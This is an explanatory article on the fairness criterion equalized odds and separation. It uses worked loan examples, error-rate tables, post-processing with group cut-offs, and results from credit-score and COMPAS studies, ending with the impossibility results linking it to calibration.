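# Equalized odds, separation and Rawls's equality of opportunity

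## Predictions, true outcomes and error rates

Equalized odds is a statistical test of fairness for systems that use predictions to make decisions about people. Banks use such systems to decide who gets a loan, and courts use them to estimate which defendants will commit another crime. A system passes when people with the same actual outcome have the same chance of each decision, whatever their group. A lending system passes for race, for example, if approval rates are equal across racial groups among applicants who would repay, and also among applicants who would not. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) named the test in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*.

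The title "Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" takes a phrase from political philosophy. Equality of opportunity is an old ideal, and the American philosopher John Rawls gave one of its best-known modern statements in 1971. Scholars dispute whether the paper's fairness test and the ideal share more than that phrase, and their disagreement depends on a few statistical terms.

### Classifiers and true labels

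A classifier is a rule that uses what a decision-maker can observe about a case to predict something the decision-maker cannot observe. A lender, for example, might use an applicant's income and credit history to predict whether the applicant would repay a loan. The unobserved fact is called the true label, written Y, and the prediction is written Ŷ (read "Y-hat"). In the simplest case, each takes two values. Y = 1 means that the applicant would repay and Y = 0 that the applicant would not. Ŷ = 1 means that the lender grants the loan and Ŷ = 0 that the lender refuses it. A lender could ignore a prediction, but here the lender always acts on it, so Ŷ stands for both the prediction and the decision.

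Some classifiers predict a fact that already exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* gives the example of a phone that unlocks when it recognises its owner's face. Others predict future events such as repayment or crime, so the true label is known only after the decision, often years later. Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, and their label was whether a person fell at least 90 days behind on at least one debt in the following 18 to 24 months. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, by the American news organisation ProPublica, studied a commercial risk score that many US courts use, and its label was a new arrest within two years.

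Both of these definitions are choices, and the choices matter. A person can commit a crime without being arrested. In the credit data, people with a score of 620 had an 18% chance of defaulting on at least one account, but only about a 2% chance of defaulting on an individual new loan. A person could therefore count as a defaulter in the data and still repay the loan a lender was considering.

### Scores and cut-offs

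Most classifiers base their yes-or-no predictions on a score, R, which is a graded prediction. The credit scores in Hardt and colleagues' data run from 300 to 850, and the COMPAS risk score runs from 1 to 10. Some scores are probabilities. If a score of 0.7 means that seven in ten people with that score repay, a single default does not prove the score wrong.

A cut-off t turns the score into a decision, with Ŷ = 1 for everyone whose score is above t and Ŷ = 0 for everyone else. The best t for a lender depends on the amount B it earns from a loan that is repaid and the amount L it loses on one that goes bad. Lending to a person who repays with probability p is profitable on average when pB > (1 − p)L, that is, when p > L/(B + L). Hardt and colleagues considered a lender that loses 82/18 times as much on a bad loan as it earns on a good one, or about four and a half times, so it breaks even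 at a repayment probability of 82%. In the textbook chapter *Classification*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) assume a ratio of six, which puts the break-even point at about 86%. A higher cut-off refuses more of the people who would default, but also more of those who would repay.

Businesses commonly use cut-offs of this kind. Until November 2025, Fannie Mae, a company that buys mortgages from American lenders, required a credit score of at least 620 from a single borrower whose loan went through its automated underwriting system, according to Orrick's *Fannie Mae updates Selling Guide, removes minimum credit score* (2025). It then dropped that requirement, and the system now applies a minimum threshold to the company's own assessment of credit risk, according to Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter Credit Risk Assessment Updates*.

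### Groups and base rates

The group, G, is the category across which one compares treatment. Barocas and colleagues use the term only for socially salient categories that have been the basis for unjustified and systematically bad treatment in the past. US law protects several of these, including race, sex, religion and disability. A classifier need not take G as an input. COMPAS does not use race, but one can still compare its scores by race.

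A group's base rate is the share of its members with Y = 1. Base rates often differ between groups. In ProPublica's tables, for example, about 51% of Black defendants had a new arrest on record within two years, compared with 39% of white defendants. These are rates of recorded arrests, and a gap between them can have many causes, some of them unjust.

### An example with two groups

Suppose 400 people apply to a lender, 200 from each of two groups. In group 1, 100 applicants would repay, and in group 2, 40 would, so the base rates are 50% and 20%. In both groups, the lender's classifier accepts 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not.

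| Group 1 | Would repay (Y = 1) | Would not repay (Y = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted (Ŷ = 1) | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Refused (Ŷ = 0) | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

| Group 2 | Would repay (Y = 1) | Would not repay (Y = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted (Ŷ = 1) | 32 | 32 | 64 |
| Refused (Ŷ = 0) | 8 | 128 | 136 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

Each table has four inner cells, two for correct decisions and two for errors. An applicant who gets a loan but would not repay it is a false positive. An applicant who would have repaid but gets no loan is a false negative. The other two cells hold the true positives and the true negatives.

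Each rate below is one cell of the table divided by a row or column total, and most confusion about these rates comes from using the wrong total. Error rates divide by column totals. The true positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1), is the share of would-be repayers who get a loan. The upright bar means "given that". The false positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0), is the share of would-be defaulters who get one. Predictive values divide by row totals. The positive predictive value, P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1), is the share of accepted applicants who repay, and the negative predictive value is the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted.

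| Rate | Share of whom | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | all applicants | 50% | 32% |
| True positive rate | those who would repay | 80% | 80% |
| False negative rate | those who would repay | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | those who would not repay | 20% | 20% |
| True negative rate | those who would not repay | 80% | 80% |
| Positive predictive value | accepted applicants | 80% | 50% |
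| Negative predictive value | refused applicants | 80% | 94% |
| Accuracy | all applicants | 80% | 80% |

The error rates agree exactly across the groups, and yet an accepted applicant from group 1 repays four times in five while an accepted applicant from group 2 repays only half the time. The arithmetic behind this is simple. In group 2, 80% of 40 people and 20% of 160 people are the same number, 32. In general, for a group with base rate p, true positive rate TPR and false positive rate FPR,

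positive predictive value = (TPR × p) / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)).

Even when both groups have the same TPR and FPR, the predictive value changes with the base rate p, which causes a well-known conflict between equal error rates and equal predictive values.

Accuracy, the share of decisions that are correct, is 80% in both groups, but it is a poor guide to how a group fares. A lender that refused every applicant from group 2 would also be right about 160 of the 200, but it would turn away all 40 people who would have repaid.

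No real lender could fill in both tables, because a lender learns whether someone repays only after granting the loan. Statisticians call this problem selective labels. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that it can badly mislead a lender that checks its record on accepted applicants alone. Everyone in that pool got a loan, so the true positive rate comes out at 100% for every group and the gap at zero, no matter whom the lender turned away. The lender in the example could calculate its acceptance rates and positive predictive values, but it would have to estimate the bottom row of each table, where small mistakes matter a good deal. If it guessed that only 4 of the refused applicants in group 2 would have repaid, when the real number is 8, it would put that group's true positive rate at 32 out of 36, or 89%, instead of 80%.

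It is also debatable whether a refused applicant has a true label. One can treat repayment as a hidden fact about each person, or as something that exists only once a loan is made. The example takes the first view and stipulates all 400 labels.

### Conditional independence

Two things are statistically independent if learning one does not change the probability of the other. In the example, the decision and the group are not independent. The lender accepts 164 of the 400 applicants, so an applicant picked at random has a 41% chance of a loan. If the applicant is known to be in group 1, the chance is 50%, and if in group 2, it is 32%.

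If one first learns that the applicant would repay, the chance of a loan is 80%, since 112 of the 140 would-be repayers get one. Then learning the applicant's group does not change the chance, because it is 80% in each group. Among those who would not repay, the chance is 20% whether or not one knows the group. The decision is therefore independent of the group conditional on the true label, written Ŷ ⊥ G | Y. Equivalently, knowing the decision does not change the chance that a would-be repayer belongs to group 1, which is 71% among those who get a loan (80 of 112) and among those who do not (20 of 28).

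Among accepted applicants, 80% of one group repay, compared with 50% of the other, so the true label depends on the group conditional on the decision.

Conditional independence is also a statistical property of the numbers and does not show what caused them. The tables do not show which features the classifier used, whether the lender set different cut-offs for the two groups, or why fewer people in group 2 would repay.

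### What "positive" means

In the loan example, the applicant wants the positive decision. In crime prediction, "positive" usually means that the system predicts a new offence, so a false positive is a person whom the system rates as dangerous but who does not reoffend. Lippert-Rasmussen (2024) points out in *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* that a false positive is therefore bad for the offender and a false negative is good.

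ProPublica's tables follow the crime convention, counting any COMPAS score above "low" as a prediction of reoffending. Of the 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest, 805 had such a score, a false positive rate of 45%. The rate for white defendants was 23%. Among defendants who did have a new arrest, 28% of the Black defendants and 48% of the white ones had been scored low. Comparing these figures with the loan example requires swapping "false positive" and "false negative", because rating a defendant who does not reoffend as risky corresponds to refusing an applicant who would have repaid, which the loan example counts as a false negative.

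The convention can vary even within lending. *Beyond Aggregate Calibration* (Boddupalli, 2026), a study of about 1.3 million loans from the lending platform LendingClub, codes default as the positive outcome. The true positive rate is then the share of defaulters the model correctly flags, which is 73% for low-income borrowers and 56% for high-income borrowers. In the loan example's terms, these are true negative rates, and the corresponding false positive rates are 27% and 44%.

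Swapping which outcome is called positive and which negative does not affect equalized odds, because the test covers both error rates and the swap only exchanges them. It does affect the weaker condition that requires only equal true positive rates. Hardt and colleagues meant that condition to protect people who repay their loans. Boddupalli cites it but treats default as the positive outcome, and so compares people who defaulted. From here on, "positive" means favourable unless stated otherwise.

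### The moral question

The lender in the example gives applicants who would repay the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to, and it does the same for applicants who would default. Its loans still go mostly to group 1. Someone from group 2 might object, and the lender might reply that it has treated like cases alike. That reply depends on the assumption that two people who would both repay are alike in the ways that matter morally.

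Rawls's principle similarly holds that people with the same talent, and the same willingness to use it, should have the same prospects of desirable social positions whatever their background. Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML*, argue that the resemblance is exact under certain assumptions, mainly that people with the same true label are equally accountable for it and deserve the same. We therefore need to settle whether equality of the two error rates is a moral requirement at all, and whether it is the one Rawls stated.

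## Equalized odds: the definition and how it is met

Hardt and colleagues define a predictor Ŷ as satisfying equalized odds with respect to group G and true label Y if Ŷ and G are independent conditional on Y, written Ŷ ⊥ G | Y. The lender's decisions in the loan example met this condition. The definition applies to labels and decisions with any number of values, but they spend most of their paper on the case where both are yes or no, because the main difficulties already appear there.

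### Two equations

For two groups and a label y, the definition requires

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = 2).

Strictly, the same must hold for Ŷ = 0. But the probability of a refusal is 1 minus the probability of an acceptance, so if the acceptance rates match, the refusal rates match too. The label takes two values, which leaves two equations:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = 2) (equal true positive rates)

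P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = 2) (equal false positive rates)

In the loan example, the first equation is 80/100 = 32/40, and the second is 20/100 = 32/160. Each additional group would add two equations.

A perfect predictor satisfies equalized odds because it has a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 0% in every group. A lender that refuses everyone also satisfies it, with both rates at 0%, and so does one that tosses a coin for each applicant. Since a classifier can satisfy equalized odds without predicting well, Hardt and colleagues look for the predictor with the lowest expected loss among those that satisfy the criterion.

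They also propose a weaker condition, which keeps the first equation and drops the second. They call it "equal opportunity", though "equal true positive rates" is a plainer name. They argue that Y = 1 is often the "advantaged" outcome, such as repaying a loan or earning a promotion, and that people who would repay should have the same chance of a loan whatever their group. The condition does not restrict how lenders treat people who would default. If the lender in the example accepted 48 of the 160 would-be defaulters in group 2, or 30% instead of 20%, it would still meet the weaker condition but would fail equalized odds. Ramnarayan (2018), in *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning*, starts from the weaker condition and weights each wrongful refusal by the harm it does, reasoning that losing a loan hurts a poor applicant more than a rich one.

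*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) lists "conditional procedure accuracy equality" and "disparate mistreatment" as synonyms for equalized odds, and uses "predictive equality" for equal false positive rates alone. Cruz and Hardt (2023) call equalized odds "error rate parity" in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*.

### Two complaints against demographic parity

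Hardt and colleagues proposed their criterion as an improvement on demographic parity, which requires a system to accept the same share of every group. They criticized demographic parity on two grounds, both of which they credited to earlier work by Cynthia Dwork and others.

Equal acceptance rates do not ensure fair treatment. Suppose the lender accepts 64 people from each group. In group 1 it chooses well, and all 64 would repay. In group 2 it has little data and picks 64 at random, of whom about 13 would repay. The acceptance rates are equal, but a would-be repayer has a 64% chance of a loan in group 1 and a 32% chance in group 2, a difference that equalized odds does not allow. This can happen without ill will, since a lender often has less data on a smaller group.

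The second complaint is that demographic parity limits usefulness, because it forbids even a perfect predictor when base rates differ. In the loan example, a perfect predictor would accept 50% of group 1 and 20% of group 2. Hardt and colleagues think it odd to call a decision discriminatory when it always matches the actual outcome. Equalized odds always permits a perfect predictor. However, this complaint depends on taking the true labels at face value. Ramnarayan replies that where past mistreatment explains the difference in base rates, those rates may be a poor guide to who should get what, and demographic parity might come closer to fairness.

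How far acceptance rates may differ under equalized odds follows from a short calculation. A group with base rate p has the acceptance rate FPR + p × (TPR − FPR). The two error rates are the same in both groups, so the gap in acceptance rates is the gap in base rates multiplied by (TPR − FPR). In the example that is 30 points × 0.6 = 18 points, the difference between 50% and 32%. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) derives from this a minimum error rate for any yes-or-no decision with equal error rates when base rates differ:

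error ≥ min(p, 1 − p) × (1 − gap in acceptance rates / gap in base rates),

where p is now the base rate of the whole population. In the example p is 35%, so the lender must get at least 14% of its decisions wrong, and it actually gets 20% wrong. If it wanted to halve the acceptance gap to 9 points and still have equal error rates, it would have to get at least 24.5% wrong. A lender that keeps equalized odds can approach demographic parity only by predicting worse.

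### How to adjust a score

Most scores do not meet the criterion. Hardt and colleagues change only the step from score to decision, which computer scientists call post-processing. The new decision may depend only on a person's score, the person's group and a random draw. The lender needs the joint distribution of scores, groups and true labels in the population to design the rule, but only the applicant's score and group to apply it.

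Suppose the lender's score sorts the 400 applicants of the loan example into three bands.

| Score band | Group 1: would repay | Group 1: would not | Group 2: would repay | Group 2: would not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70 | 10 | 20 | 16 |
| Middle | 20 | 20 | 12 | 16 |
| Low | 10 | 70 | 8 | 128 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 40 | 160 |

The method starts with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve for each group, which shows the score's false positive rate and true positive rate at every possible cut-off. With three bands, there are four possible cut-offs, so each curve has four points.

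| Who gets a loan | Group 1: FPR, TPR | Group 2: FPR, TPR |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| High band | 10%, 70% | 10%, 50% |
| High and middle bands | 30%, 90% | 20%, 80% |
| Everybody | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |

Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point. A single cut-off fails here because the two middle rows differ across the groups. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (Benger and Ligett, 2026) points out that, in general, a single cut-off suffices only when the score already meets the criterion. Separate cut-offs for the two groups also fail here, since no useful point of group 1 matches any point of group 2. Real curves have many more points, but they may cross only at a poor trade-off, or only at the two ends, where the lender accepts nobody or everybody.

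By choosing between two cut-offs at random, the lender can reach any point on the straight line between them. If it tosses a fair coin for each group 1 applicant to choose between the two middle cut-offs, the group's rates are halfway between the rates for those cut-offs, at a 20% false positive rate and an 80% true positive rate. In practice the lender accepts everyone in the high band, refuses everyone in the low band and tosses the coin only for the middle band. Weighting the coin gives the other points on the line. By also making some decisions purely at random, the lender can reach every point below the curve, down to the diagonal where repayers and defaulters have the same chance of a loan.

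Both groups can reach the points that lie under both curves. In the example, group 2's curve never rises above group 1's and touches it at (20%, 80%), so the shared region is the region under group 2's curve. Finally, the lender picks the shared point with the lowest expected loss. If it counts a bad loan and a missed good loan as equally costly, the best point is (20%, 80%). The lender then uses an ordinary cut-off below the middle band for group 2 and the coin toss for group 1, which produces the pair of tables in the original loan example.

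Without the constraint, the lender would do best to lend only to the high band in both groups, and would make 76 errors in 400 decisions. The constraint raises this to 80. Most of the change affects the middle band of group 2, where 12 of 28 people would repay. The lender would otherwise refuse these people, but now must lend to all of them.

Another drawback of the coin toss is that two group 1 applicants with the same middle score can get different decisions, while a group 2 applicant with that score always gets the loan. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) objects that the rule ignores the score between the two cut-offs, however accurate the score is, and that members of one group cannot obtain the odds offered to another. A more common objection, which *Classification* records, is that the method openly uses group membership and sets a different standard for each group.

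Equal true positive rates are easier to achieve. The lender has to match only the height of the two curves, and a fine-grained score's curve passes through every height, so one fixed cut-off per group is enough. Allowing a little slack in equalized odds can also remove the need to randomize. In an example by Cruz and Hardt, randomizing was no longer necessary once the groups' error rates could differ by up to 0.05.

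### Why adjusting the best score is enough

The adjusted rule uses only the score and the group. Hardt and colleagues prove that if the score is the best possible one, a lender could not do better by building equalized odds into its model from the start, with access to every detail about each applicant. The best possible score is the true probability that Y = 1 given everything the lender can observe about the person, including the group. An optimal equalized odds classifier can always take the form of a rule based on that score and the group.

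The proof starts with any classifier that uses all of an applicant's features and meets the criterion, and replaces it with a rule that depends only on score, group and chance. For each applicant, the new rule picks at random another person from the same group with the same best score, and gives the applicant the decision that the classifier would give to that person. Among people with the same score and group, the remaining features carry no information about repayment, because the score is already the probability of repayment given all the features. Repayers and defaulters in each group therefore get loans as often as before, so the error rates and expected loss stay the same. The same argument covers any criterion that depends only on decisions, groups and true labels, including equal true positive rates. For that weaker condition, Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation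 of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, use formulas for the group cut-offs to estimate the lowest error that any classifier can reach for a given permitted gap.

Real scores only approximate the best one, and a second theorem limits the extra loss this causes. Let d be the largest difference, over all cut-offs, groups and true labels, between the share of people whose real score is above the cut-off and the share whose best score is. The loss from adjusting the real score then exceeds the lowest possible loss under the criterion by at most 2√2 × d, or about 2.8 times d. The best classifier that meets the criterion may still perform poorly, or have a much higher loss than the original, unadjusted predictor.

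Researchers spent years looking for something better than adjustment, which is known not to be optimal for some scores and loss functions. To test whether such cases matter in practice, Cruz and Hardt, who helped define the criterion, trained about 11,000 models on six data sets. Most of the tasks, such as predicting income or employment, came from the US census bureau's American Community Survey. Some models were trained using methods that build in fairness before or during training. On each data set, Cruz and Hardt took the most accurate model and set group-specific cut-offs for different permitted gaps between groups. At every permitted gap, the adjusted model matched or beat all the others, allowing for statistical error. The result covers tables of data with fairly simple columns, as they did not test images or text.

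### The credit-score study

Hardt and colleagues tried the method on their American credit scores from 2003, with four groups: Asian, white non-Hispanic, Hispanic and Black. As before, their lender breaks even when 82% of borrowers do not default. They compared five lending rules, each the most profitable under its own constraint.

| Rule | Constraint | Profit, as share of maximum |
|---|---|---|
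| Maximum profit | None; each group has its own cut-off, at the score where 82% of the group do not default | 100% |
| Single cut-off | One cut-off for all, where 82% of people overall do not default | 99.3% |
| Equal true positive rates | The same share of non-defaulters qualifies in every group | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | The same share of non-defaulters and the same share of defaulters qualify in every group | 80.2% |
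| Demographic parity | The same share of each group qualifies | 69.8% |

The single cut-off costs the lender almost nothing, but under it Black people who would not default find it much harder to get a loan than white or Asian people who would not. Demographic parity reverses the pattern. *Classification* reruns the comparison at its higher cost ratio of six, and finds that the true positive rate for Asian people is twice the rate for Black people under the maximum-profit rule, while the false positive rate for Black people is more than three times the rate for Asian people under demographic parity.

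Requiring equal true positive rates costs the lender 7.2% of its maximum profit. Equalized odds, which also requires equal false positive rates, costs it 19.8%. The added requirement is expensive because the score predicts better for some groups than for others. Its ROC curve is highest for white people, who are also about three quarters of the 174,047 people for whom the data contain both a score and an outcome. Under equal true positive rates, the lender must accept the same share of good payers in every group, but it can still use the better predictions for white applicants to turn away more of those who would default. Equalized odds prevents this by requiring that defaulters in every group have the same chance of a loan. The lender must then treat the score as though it predicted as poorly for every group as it does for the hardest one to predict. Because bad loans are expensive for this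 lender, it also lends more cautiously, and non-defaulters in all groups find it slightly harder to get a loan. Hardt and colleagues count the expense partly as a merit, since it gives the lender a reason to improve its predictions for the worst-predicted group.

The order of the rules seems more reliable than the size of the gaps between them. The percentages come from a 2016 calculation on 2003 data, and Hardt and colleagues chose default on any account as the label partly because its higher rate makes the difference between the two conditions easier to see. Because the data are aggregates, they can be used to move the cut-offs but not to retrain the score. *Classification* warns that this may overstate the loss of profit, since a real lender could retrain its score with the criterion in mind. It omits the profit figures for that reason and because the assumed costs are rather arbitrary.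 The warning is consistent with the optimality theorem, which guarantees that adjustment is enough only for a score that is already close to the best possible.

### What it costs on newer evidence

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, imposed common fairness constraints on models built from the COMPAS data. They argue that the label, a new arrest, magnifies racial disparities, so a constrained model that predicts arrests slightly less well may be no worse at identifying dangerous people. They think it could even predict violent crime better. This is a fair objection to treating lost accuracy as lost public safety, but it is also a problem for equalized odds, which compares error rates using the same label.

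Even measured by ordinary accuracy, the loss from narrowing gaps in error rates can be small. *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) compares a new method with an unconstrained model and several other fairness methods on the COMPAS data, measuring the gap as the largest difference between groups in true or false positive rates. The new method tied with one other for the smallest gap, and its accuracy was within 0.003 of the best. That gap may not have been zero, so the result does not show how much accuracy would be lost under exact equality. Better prediction should reduce the loss, as Hardt and colleagues expected. Meursault, Moulton and colleagues (2025) make a similar case in *One threshold doesn't fit all*. They use US credit bureau data to study separate lending cut-offs for lower-income neighbourhoods, and suggest that more accurate models may put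 policymakers in a better position to adopt fairness measures.

The adjustment may also fail to equalize error rates. The theory assumes that the relationship between scores, groups and labels is known exactly, but in practice it has to be estimated from a sample. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied the group cut-offs in Fairlearn, a widely used open-source toolkit, to data on criminal justice, lending, health care, education and other areas. Narla then measured the gap in error rates among people whose data had not been used to set the cut-offs. Across 21 pairings of a data set and a model, the gap narrowed in 15 and widened in six. In data on law school students it fell from 0.528 to 0.007 for one model, and in data on agricultural loans it grew from 0.073 to 0.177.

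Three of the six failures involved random forests, models that combine many decision trees and can fit their training records almost perfectly. Narla chose the cut-offs on those same records, and cut-offs chosen this way work poorly on new people. The other three started with gaps below 0.08, which left little to correct. Very small groups also distort the measurement. The COMPAS test set contained seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. With them included, one model's gap before adjustment was 1.000, the largest possible value. Without the groups of fewer than 30 people, it was 0.296.

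## Separation: the same condition for decisions, a stronger one for scores

The textbook chapter *Classification* calls the idea behind equalized odds "separation". A score R satisfies separation if it is independent of the group G conditional on the true label Y, written R ⊥ G | Y. For a lender, this means that the scores of people who would repay follow the same distribution in every group, and so do the scores of people who would default. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan condition on Y because it can serve as a measure of merit, so that people with the same label have an equal claim to acceptance. A lender may then accept a larger share of one group only because a larger share of that group would repay.

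Separation and equalized odds have the same definition, except that separation uses R where equalized odds uses Ŷ. Hardt and colleagues, who named equalized odds, also apply the term to scores, so the two names are formally synonyms. In practice, "equalized odds" usually refers to a yes-or-no decision, while "separation" also covers scores. The difference matters because a score must meet a stronger condition than a decision.

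### Decisions

For a yes-or-no decision, separation immediately gives the two equations of equalized odds, equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. The reverse takes one more step. Suppose every group has the same true positive rate, TPR. The overall chance that a would-be repayer gets a loan is the average of the groups' rates, weighted by each group's share of the repayers:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1) = Σ P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = g) × P(G = g | Y = 1) = TPR × 1 = TPR,

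where the sum runs over all groups g. A repayer's chance of a loan is therefore TPR whether or not one knows the group, and the chance of a refusal is 1 − TPR either way. The same calculation with the false positive rate covers the defaulters. Together they give Ŷ ⊥ G | Y, so for yes-or-no decisions the two error-rate equations and separation are exactly equivalent.

### Scores

If a score satisfies separation, then any cut-off t that the lender applies to everyone gives equalized odds. If repayers' scores have the same distribution in both groups, the same share of repayers is above t in both, and likewise for defaulters. Conversely, a score that gives equalized odds at every possible cut-off satisfies separation. The share of repayers with a score of exactly 2, for example, is the share with 2 or more minus the share with more than 2, so if the shares match at every cut-off, the distributions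 match too.

Equalized odds at one cut-off guarantees much less. Suppose the lender's score is 1, 2 or 3, and that in both groups 60% of would-be defaulters score 1, 30% score 2 and 10% score 3. The scores of would-be repayers are distributed as follows.

| Would-be repayers | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Accepted if cut-off is "2 or more" | Accepted if cut-off is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 20% | 40% | 40% | 80% | 40% |
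| Group 2 | 20% | 60% | 20% | 80% | 20% |

With a cut-off of "2 or more", the lender accepts 80% of repayers and 40% of defaulters in each group, so its decisions meet equalized odds. The score does not satisfy separation, because repayers in group 1 get the top score twice as often as repayers in group 2. If the lender raised its cut-off to 3, it would accept 40% of the repayers in group 1 and 20% of those in group 2. If it instead kept the current cut-off and offered a lower interest rate to people who score 3, repayers in both groups would be equally likely to get a loan, but those in group 1 would be twice as likely to get the lower rate. An auditor who checks only the decisions at the current cut-off would miss this difference in scores.

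A score can also fail separation in a way that is easy to repair. If a score satisfies separation and everyone in group 1 is then given an extra point, group 1 has an unfair advantage under a common cut-off. The lender can cancel this by setting group 1's cut-off one point higher, without any coin tosses. Hardt and colleagues call the two groups' ROC curves "matching" in this case, because the curves pass through the same points, though at different cut-offs. The curves are "identical" if the score satisfies separation, since each cut-off then puts both groups at the same point. Hardt and colleagues warn that a score with matching curves may still be biased by group.

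### Equal average scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proposed two conditions that are weaker than separation and described them as generalizations of equal error rates. Balance for the positive class requires that people with Y = 1 have the same average score in each group, and balance for the negative class requires the same of people with Y = 0. If the score is just the decision, coded 1 or 0, the average score of people with Y = 1 is the true positive rate, and the two conditions together are equalized odds.

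For a graded score, however, two groups can have the same average but different distributions. Suppose repayers in group 1 get the scores 1, 2 and 3 in the proportions 20%, 60% and 20%, and repayers in group 2 in the proportions 30%, 40% and 30%. Both groups average 2, so the score is balanced for repayers. But a cut-off of "2 or more" accepts 80% of the repayers in group 1 and 70% in group 2, and a cut-off of 3 accepts 20% and 30%. A balanced score can thus violate equalized odds at every cut-off except those that accept or reject everyone. A score can also satisfy equalized odds at a cut-off without being balanced. In the earlier table, the groups matched at "2 or more", but the average scores of repayers were 2.2 and 2.0.

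Averages also depend on the numbers assigned to the scores. If the lender relabelled its top score from 3 to 4, the averages in the balanced example would become 2.2 and 2.3. This would not affect separation, because everyone would stay in the same band. Balance therefore makes most sense when the numbers themselves have meaning, as in the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, where each score is an estimated probability.

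### Acceptance rates

Because the gap in acceptance rates under equalized odds is the gap in base rates multiplied by (TPR − FPR), groups with equal base rates also have equal acceptance rates. Equalized odds then implies demographic parity. The same is true of a score. For a group with base rate p,

P(R = r | G = g) = p × P(R = r | Y = 1) + (1 − p) × P(R = r | Y = 0).

Separation makes the two conditional probabilities on the right the same for all groups. If p is also the same, all groups have the same overall distribution of scores.

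If the base rates differ, the gap in acceptance rates disappears only when TPR = FPR, so the lender accepts defaulters as readily as repayers. Equalized odds and demographic parity are therefore compatible only if base rates are equal or the decisions are unrelated to repayment. As *Classification* points out, this result depends on the true label having only two values. Suppose that applicants either default, repay late or repay on time, and that in both groups a lender accepts 20% of the defaulters, 50% of the late payers and 80% of those who pay on time. Group 1 is 40% defaulters, 20% late payers and 40% on-time payers, and group 2 is 20%, 60% and 20%. The lender accepts half of each group, even though its decisions satisfy separation and depend on the outcome, and the two groups have different distributions of outcomes.

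### The conflict with sufficiency

Separation compares people with the same outcome, while sufficiency compares people with the same score and requires their true label to be independent of group, written Y ⊥ G | R. For a yes-or-no decision, this means the same positive predictive value and the same negative predictive value in every group. A related property, calibration within groups, requires the score to be an accurate probability in each group, so that 70% of the people in each group with a score of 0.7 repay. Any score that satisfies sufficiency can be calibrated within groups by replacing each score value with the share of people at that value who repay.

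Models often come close to sufficiency without any effort to make them fair. In *Classification*, Barocas and colleagues trained a random forest to predict income from census data for California, Texas and Florida, with no fairness constraint. Its scores were close to calibrated for each of the three largest racial groups and for both sexes. Models rarely satisfy separation without such a constraint, because the two conditions conflict whenever base rates differ between groups and prediction is imperfect.

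The proof is easiest in terms of odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen. The formula for positive predictive value (PPV) can be rearranged as

PPV / (1 − PPV) = (TPR / FPR) × p / (1 − p).

The odds that an accepted applicant repays are thus the odds for the group as a whole, multiplied by TPR / FPR. In the loan example this multiplier is 80/20 = 4. The odds of repayment in group 1 are 1 to 1, so among accepted applicants they are 4 to 1, or 80%. In group 2 they are 1 to 4, so among accepted applicants they are 1 to 1, or 50%. For refused applicants the odds of repayment follow from the negative predictive value (NPV):

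(1 − NPV) / NPV = ((1 − TPR) / (1 − FPR)) × p / (1 − p).

Equalized odds gives every group the same two multipliers, so if the groups' base rates differ, their predictive values must differ too, unless a multiplier is zero or infinite. That happens only when the accepted applicants, or the refused ones, are all defaulters or all repayers. (If the lender accepts everyone or no one, the one multiplier that applies is 1, and predictive values differ just as base rates do.) Both multipliers can be zero or infinite at once only if the classifier is always right or always wrong. The textbook's version of the result requires only a false positive rate above zero, which overlooks the always-wrong classifier. This exception is harmless, since the lender could reverse every decision and have a perfect classifier.

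For scores, Kleinberg and colleagues proved a conflict between calibration within groups and the two balance conditions. Let y be the average score of repayers and x the average score of defaulters. If the score is calibrated, the average score in a group equals its base rate, so p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, which rearranges to

x = (1 − y) × p / (1 − p).

Suppose repayers average 0.8. With a base rate of 50%, defaulters must then average 0.2, and with a base rate of 20%, they must average 0.05. Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups, and when base rates differ this is possible only with perfect prediction (y = 1 and x = 0). Because balance is weaker than separation, the theorem also rules out combining separation with calibration. It applies to human judgments as well as algorithms. It also holds approximately, so a score that comes close to meeting all three conditions must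 either predict almost perfectly or be used on groups with almost equal base rates.

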